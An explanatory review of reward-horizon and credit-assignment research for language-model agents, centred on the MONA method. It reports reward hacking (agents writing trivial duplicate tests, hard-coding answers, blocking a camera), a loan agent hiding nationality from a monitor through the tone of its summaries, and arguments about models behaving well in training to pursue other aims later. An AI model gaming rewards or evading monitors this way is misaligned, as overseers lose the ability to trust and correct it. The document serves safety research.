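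These experiments allowed 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so they provide little evidence about very long tasks. Step credit was less reliable on research questions. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research. The model scored 34.3% when trained with GRPO, 13.3% with GiGPO and 39.2% with Self-Credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO stopped after 6.7 turns on average and never opened any of the documents that the benchmark marks as correct. That looks short-sighted, although the researchers did not establish why it happened.

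Self-Credit's lead on BrowseComp-Plus is also less certain than it looks, because the test had only 83 questions. For the smaller model, 8.5 points is about seven questions, though Yin and colleagues averaged the results over three runs.

### Rewards for visible progress

Step credit can reward steps that only look like progress, and a poor measure of each step's contribution can be worse than none. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts, the 8-billion-weight model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. They think it was pursuing the bonus for cited evidence. Its score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, below the 32.1% of SUPO, which gives every token the same credit.

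Credit is hard to measure because a record of past attempts may not contain enough information to determine it. Zhang proves this with a simple case. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools based on something its log doesn't record, and every logged attempt succeeds. The first tool might work everywhere and the second only where the agent used it, or the reverse could be true. Both possibilities produce identical logs, so an experimenter would have to restore the same situation and try both tools to learn which deserves more credit. HCAPO measures how plausible an action looks after a success, not whether the action caused it.

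In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that the usual evaluations may not catch such errors. Researchers increasingly use step-by-step measures both to train agents and to evaluate them. If the training and evaluation measures share the same assumptions about what counts as progress, an agent can improve on both without getting better at finishing the task.

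### Turn limits, episode ends and longer tests

Even when credit covers the whole episode, it can't cover what happens afterwards. A coding agent whose patch passes the tests gets the full reward even if the patch makes next month's changes harder. Limits on the number of turns make the episode end sooner. In Sokoban, Wang and colleagues found that agents allowed one move per turn solved 12% of puzzles, while those allowed six solved 34%. They attribute the improvement to planning. But episodes had at most five turns, so agents allowed one move per turn could make only five moves in total, and some of the improvement may come from being allowed more moves.

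The step-level parts of HCAPO and GACA use ordinary discounting, which favours quick success, but *RAGEN* and *CompactionRL* do not use it. HCAPO shortened WebShop attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Tan and colleagues attribute this to removing redundant actions, but discounting may have contributed.

The most direct test of whether these limits make agents short-sighted would be to train agents on episodes of different lengths and then give them all the same longer tasks. Few experiments come close to this. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They stopped the training attempts after two hours at first, then four and finally six. A second language model graded what the agent had produced by then.

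| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9 |
| After the two-hour stage | 57.3 |
| After the four-hour stage | 58.7 |
| After the six-hour stage | 62.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the agent's test attempts already averaged 8.9 hours, longer than any of the training limits. If the two-hour limit had made it neglect work that pays off later, its score should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The agent had learned to work for long periods by imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet's full-length attempts, and training on short attempts evidently didn't undo this.

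The larger gain at six hours might come from longer episodes or from more training, since each stage continued from the previous one and the six-hour agent had trained the most. Smaller gains on other benchmarks, such as a rise from 60.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified, don't show which explanation is right either.

*h1* (2025) instead joins short problems into chains and lengthens the chains in stages. It starts with short chains because rewards on long ones are rare. A model that solves each problem half the time completes a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. In a group of eight attempts, all would then fail more than 99% of the time, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. The paper compares the staged schedule with training only on the longest chains, and reports that the staged schedule's gains extended to harder tasks not built from chains.

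Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air either in one long context window or across several shorter windows linked by summaries. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench when trained and tested in a single 160,000-token window, and 66.4% when trained and tested with up to four 80,000-token windows. The agent trained with summaries scored only 61.8% when tested in the single long window. Much of its advantage therefore depended on working under the conditions it had trained in.

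None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training horizon. An experiment that did would train agents from the same starting model, with the same total amount of training but different episode limits. It would also need to test them on tasks where early work brings a benefit only after the shortest episode limit has passed, since an agent can do well on many long tasks by making steady visible progress.

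## Short reward horizons by design, and whether the agent's aims stay short

Engineers who train agents on long tasks usually want credit to reach further back. Some safety researchers want the opposite, because training that credits an early action for a later success will also do so when the agent didn't deserve the success. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests, then writes a program, and earns reward for every test the program passes. If that reward counts towards the test-writing step, training will favour easy tests. Crediting each step only with its own reward removes this incentive.

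Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Developers usually deal with hacks by noticing them and correcting the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to stop working once agents find hacks that their overseers can't recognise, so they designed a training method that doesn't rely on detecting them.

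### An objective one step long

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the return, which includes later rewards. For an action *a_t* in state *s_t*, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") replaces those later rewards with a judgement made now:

*r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)*

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward, and *r^A* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The learning algorithm in effect uses a discount factor of zero. The overseer can think as far ahead as it likes, but it must judge the action without looking at what the action led to.

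In the coding task that Farquhar and colleagues used, the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, and the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Over the whole episode, thorough tests lead to a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent gets 0.1 for either choice at the step where it makes it. Training then favours neither, and whether the agent writes thorough tests depends on the habits it started with.

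Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using diagrams that trace how an action can affect the reward. A MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. It therefore still has an incentive to make the current action look better than it is, and hacks that fit within one step remain possible. In some runs, for example, the agent wrote a program that simply listed the right answer for each test.

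### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Both methods received the same rewards in the experiments and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. Two of the three tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

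In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored far higher, while the monitor detected almost nothing. It had learned to write more doubtful summaries for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, and then to act on the tone. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected the MONA agent's.

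The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can earn twice the reward by blocking the camera's view with one box and then getting both boxes into the hole. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended. They mostly solved for the best behaviour exactly, but also trained neural networks with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for those networks, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

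| Result | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: reward during training | Higher | Lower |
| Coding: score on hidden tests | Lower | Higher |
| Loans: average decision reward | Close to 1 | About 0.4 |
| Camera: hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Camera: behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

To test whether MONA avoided the hacks only because it never came across them, Farquhar and colleagues started some Camera Dropbox networks from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced that policy with the intended behaviour.

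In the loan experiment, the monitor may have had little to do with the agent's concealment. Farquhar and colleagues take the result as a sign that ordinary training can teach a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But in one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. Even so, the agent did learn across two steps to pass on information it wasn't supposed to use.

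All three tasks were designed to make a hack easy to find, and the language model tasks had only two steps. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents never settled on the collusion the researchers were looking for, so this environment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

### What the overseer has to supply

MONA nearly always gives up some measured reward, because it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan task it gave up 0.6 out of a possible 1, all of it reward the designers didn't want the agent to earn. Giving up reward would matter more if the ordinary agent's strategy were both surprising and good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not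 have approved it.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy, maximising one step at a time produces optimal behaviour. One-step value updates account for distant rewards by the same principle. If the approval instead reflects the value of the next state under some expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas imitating the expert would only match it.

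In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied how many steps of reward the agent could optimise before the approval took over. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. As the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. The range of these safe horizons grew when blocking the camera took more boxes. However, a designer usually wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and would have to estimate it on the low side.

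Later tests of MONA have been small. Heath replaced the calculated approval with a classifier that learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance of completing the hack, which requires blocking a camera and then scoring twice. The low score may reflect the short training, a poor approval signal or both. It is still unknown whether longer training with a learned overseer would teach the task or bring back the hack.

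Evidence from ordinary training suggests that a step-by-step reward might miss the value of steps that help only later. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that learned to write code over several turns from a reward for the whole attempt. That reward rose by 0.331 during training while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097, so the agents improved by taking steps that looked slightly worse. Training on the step scores would have discouraged such steps, whether they were useful groundwork or the beginnings of a hack. An approval reward could do better than a step score if the overseer recognised groundwork.

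In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### Short training and long thinking

An agent rewarded only for its present step can still learn to think about later ones. A chess pupil whose teacher marks each move on its merits will get better marks by looking ten moves ahead. Similarly, an agent that earns approval for actions with good long-term effects has a reason to predict those effects.

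Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2020 and doubted that short-horizon training would be of much use. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, agreed that it probably wouldn't produce short-sighted thinking in a generally intelligent system, but he thought its main benefit came from the incentives instead. A small mistake in a long-run reward can make a disastrous plan score best, since the agent is free to search for any route to the reward. This is less likely with a small mistake in approval, because someone would have to approve of the plan's steps as they came up.

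Ngo replied that this compares a simple approval rule with a demanding reward. Suppose an agent's job is to collect berries, and its supervisor approves of any action that should lead to more berries. Money and influence also lead to more berries, so the agent learns to seek them, as it would have under an ordinary reward. Shah answered that the supervisor would object on seeing the agent try to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought a supervisor who noticed this could equally well have corrected an ordinary reward.

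They disagreed most about how people judge actions. Ngo thought that for difficult tasks, approval has to come from predicting outcomes and rating them, and that it is easier to wait and see the outcomes. For instance, if an agent sends an email, an ordinary reward can be given after the reply arrives, whereas approval has to be given before anyone knows how the email was received. Shah thought people often judge an action by standards other than its predicted results. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps because it would have AI assistance and much more time.

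Ngo pointed out that waiting for the outcome can reward deception. If a supervisor reviews the whole attempt before approving each action, and the agent has fooled the supervisor by the end, every action that contributed to the deception earns approval. The learning algorithm is still short-sighted, but the supervisor has done the long-range credit assignment for it.

Farquhar and colleagues later produced a version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The approval therefore didn't depend on the later decision of the agent being trained. The agent still learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which led the frozen model to decide by nationality. This is why MONA's approval has to depend on how good an action seems to the overseer.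 Many methods that give credit to individual steps of a language model agent, such as HCAPO, calculate that credit from outcomes, so they don't offer this protection.

A related worry is that the agent will learn to impress the overseer with actions that achieve nothing. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that a MONA agent has an incentive to make its present action look as good as possible. They expect the results to be mostly useless rather than dangerous, because no single step has much effect on the world. In replies to readers of the post, they pointed out that performance on the real task rose during training in both language model experiments, so the agents had learned more than how to impress the overseer. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would catch simple mistakes without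 making approval depend on distant outcomes.

A model can also learn foresight from the text it imitates. Pretraining doesn't score a model on the effects of its predictions, but it still teaches the model to continue the plans in human writing, so a developer who then applies MONA starts with a model that already plans. In KLong, an agent learned to work for hours by imitating another model, and still did so after training on two-hour attempts. MONA might likewise leave an existing long-range habit in place if the habit didn't reduce the approval the agent received. Farquhar and colleagues concede a more worrying possibility, which they credit to Ngo. An agent whose goals differ from its reward might choose a present action that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't rule it out.

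### Selection among short-sighted learners

Long-range behaviour can also return when someone adds a second optimiser around the first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, designed a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own later self. Its reward depends on its present action and the one before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
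|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should defect, and agents trained with a simple policy gradient method did so almost without exception.

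Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, and selection was based only on the reward from the last step of each interval. Yet the learners often learned to cooperate. Those that had been cooperating tended to score higher at selection, so they were more likely to be copied. The effect was strongest with large populations and frequent selection.

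Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators score well on average even though rewards are not summed over time. In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a policy gradient on the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if this outer loop worked only by lengthening the horizon.

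One of the failures involved no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained five agents by Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and three of them kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action. The agents' actions came in runs, so they mostly tried defecting just after they had defected, when it earned −0.5, and cooperating just after they had cooperated, when it earned 0. As a result, defecting looked no better on average than cooperating. The agents weren't looking ahead; their rewards depended partly on their past actions, and the learning algorithm couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the current action.

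As a remedy, the researchers moved the agents between copies of the game after each step, so that one agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, although it could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy worked poorly in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further, which made them easier to predict. Only recommenders with accuracy above 60% changed their users' interests more than the ordinary ones did.

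These systems are tiny, and in the game a policy is a single number, but the experiments show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't by itself make the whole training procedure short-sighted. A developer might train several models with MONA, test them on long tasks and release the one that does best. That choice favours any long-range behaviour that improves the test results, including hacks. The selection pressure would be weak with a handful of candidates, but repeated rounds would make it stronger.

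### Aims that outlast the episode

In Krueger's game, the designer meant the agents to care about one step, but the population-based training procedure rewarded them over a longer span. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span that training actually rewards, whatever anyone intended.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Developers train chatbots to be harmless in short conversations, but they want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. Carlsmith argues that much current safety training uses short episodes that are meant to instil concern about what happens decades later.

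Training penalises a model that sacrifices reward within an episode for a later aim, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. A model can escape that penalty by behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own aims afterwards. The basic argument against aims that extend past the episode is therefore the same for short and long episodes, but Carlsmith thinks long episodes make such aims somewhat more likely, because they give a model practice at predicting and reasoning about distant consequences, which it could use to pursue a long-range aim. He also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year would more readily extend its concern to the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He calls that intuition very hazy, and it is hard to see what evidence supports it.

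Carlsmith treats separately the case where developers use short episodes to instil long-range aims. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for every reward, but it can reward actions that seem likely to raise profits. If this works as hoped, the model comes to care about next year's profit for its own sake, an aim that extends beyond the episode. It might instead come to care only about how its actions are assessed.

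MONA's approval is a reward of this kind, so Carlsmith's worry applies to it. He adds that such assessments are imprecise. An assessor may see that a plan will probably make money but not whether it will also do a lot of harm. A reward based on actual results could distinguish profitable plans that do a lot of harm from those that don't, and so could favour one aim over the other. MONA excludes that information by design, because waiting for results lets multi-step hacks earn reward. A designer therefore has to weigh a known incentive to hack against a less certain risk of instilling the wrong long-range aim.

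### Long projects with short-horizon systems

An agent that cares only about its immediate reward might still be useful for long projects. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes the next step and cares only about the reward for that proposal. If the user can recognise good steps but can't think of them, the system's best way to earn reward is to propose steps that lead to the money. The user steers the project, and the system's own aims don't extend beyond the next proposal.

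The argument depends on checking being easier than inventing. Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work where the user can be fooled, which is bad but much less dangerous than plans for taking power. He thinks much safety research can be checked in this way, including short experiments, searches for bugs and paper drafts that people then review.

He also lists reasons for doubt. Some important tasks may be too hard even to check. Developers may not control a model's aims well enough to keep them short. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one, for example by running it in a loop with a distant goal. And companies may find that agents trained directly on long-term results do better, and would then probably train those instead. This last concern has become more serious as reinforcement learning on whole tasks has become normal for language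 model agents.

### How patient language models say they are

Researchers have tried to measure the time preferences of language models directly, mostly by adapting questionnaires written for people. A typical question offers a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. A common way to summarise the answers is to assume that an amount *A* after a delay of *D* days is worth

*A / (1 + k·D)*

where a higher *k* means less patience. This curve is called hyperbolic. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, unlike the exponential discounting used in reinforcement learning.

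Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates (*k*) below 0.005 in language models, compared with about 0.013 in people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and more than $67 to the models. Reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient, so *k* isn't stable even within a family of models.

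They also tested whether models take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and were told when the money had to be available. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to do this with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

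A small model can therefore seem patient while failing to work out when money will arrive. Its apparent patience is also easy to change. Adding a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B's hidden states at one layer multiplied the odds that it would choose a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The same vector shifted its free-form advice from immediate problems towards long-range strategy, although stronger versions made the writing worse.

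Other studies disagree about how orderly models' time preferences are. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew relative to the delay. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), however, GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and the fit improved as models got larger. But that analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so it left out the kind of disorder that *Sparks of Rationality* reports. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same curve to older models and judged their discounting more irrational than rational.

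Instructions also affect whether models prefer sooner or later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasised the future or the present. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. Models that reasoned correctly about the task also favoured the future when deciding as an AI rather than on behalf of a person.

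These results are modest evidence against the idea that short training horizons make a model impatient. Language models are trained to predict one token at a time, and much of their later training has used short conversations, yet some models' answers favor waiting longer than people would. Those answers may only reflect text about saving and investing in the training data. A model gains nothing from a hypothetical $100, so it may just be recommending patience as a sensible adviser would.

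The answers are also weak evidence about aims in Carlsmith's sense. A model with an aim that outlasts the episode would give something up during training, or behave differently when it believed training was over, to bring about a later result. A questionnaire about money tests for neither. In Krueger's experiments, by contrast, agents could be seen giving up reward at one step and collecting it at the next. Similar tests on language models would need real tasks in which giving something up early brings a later benefit, and models that differ only in the reward horizon of their training. None of the questionnaire studies varied that horizon, so they can't link it to how patient a model is.
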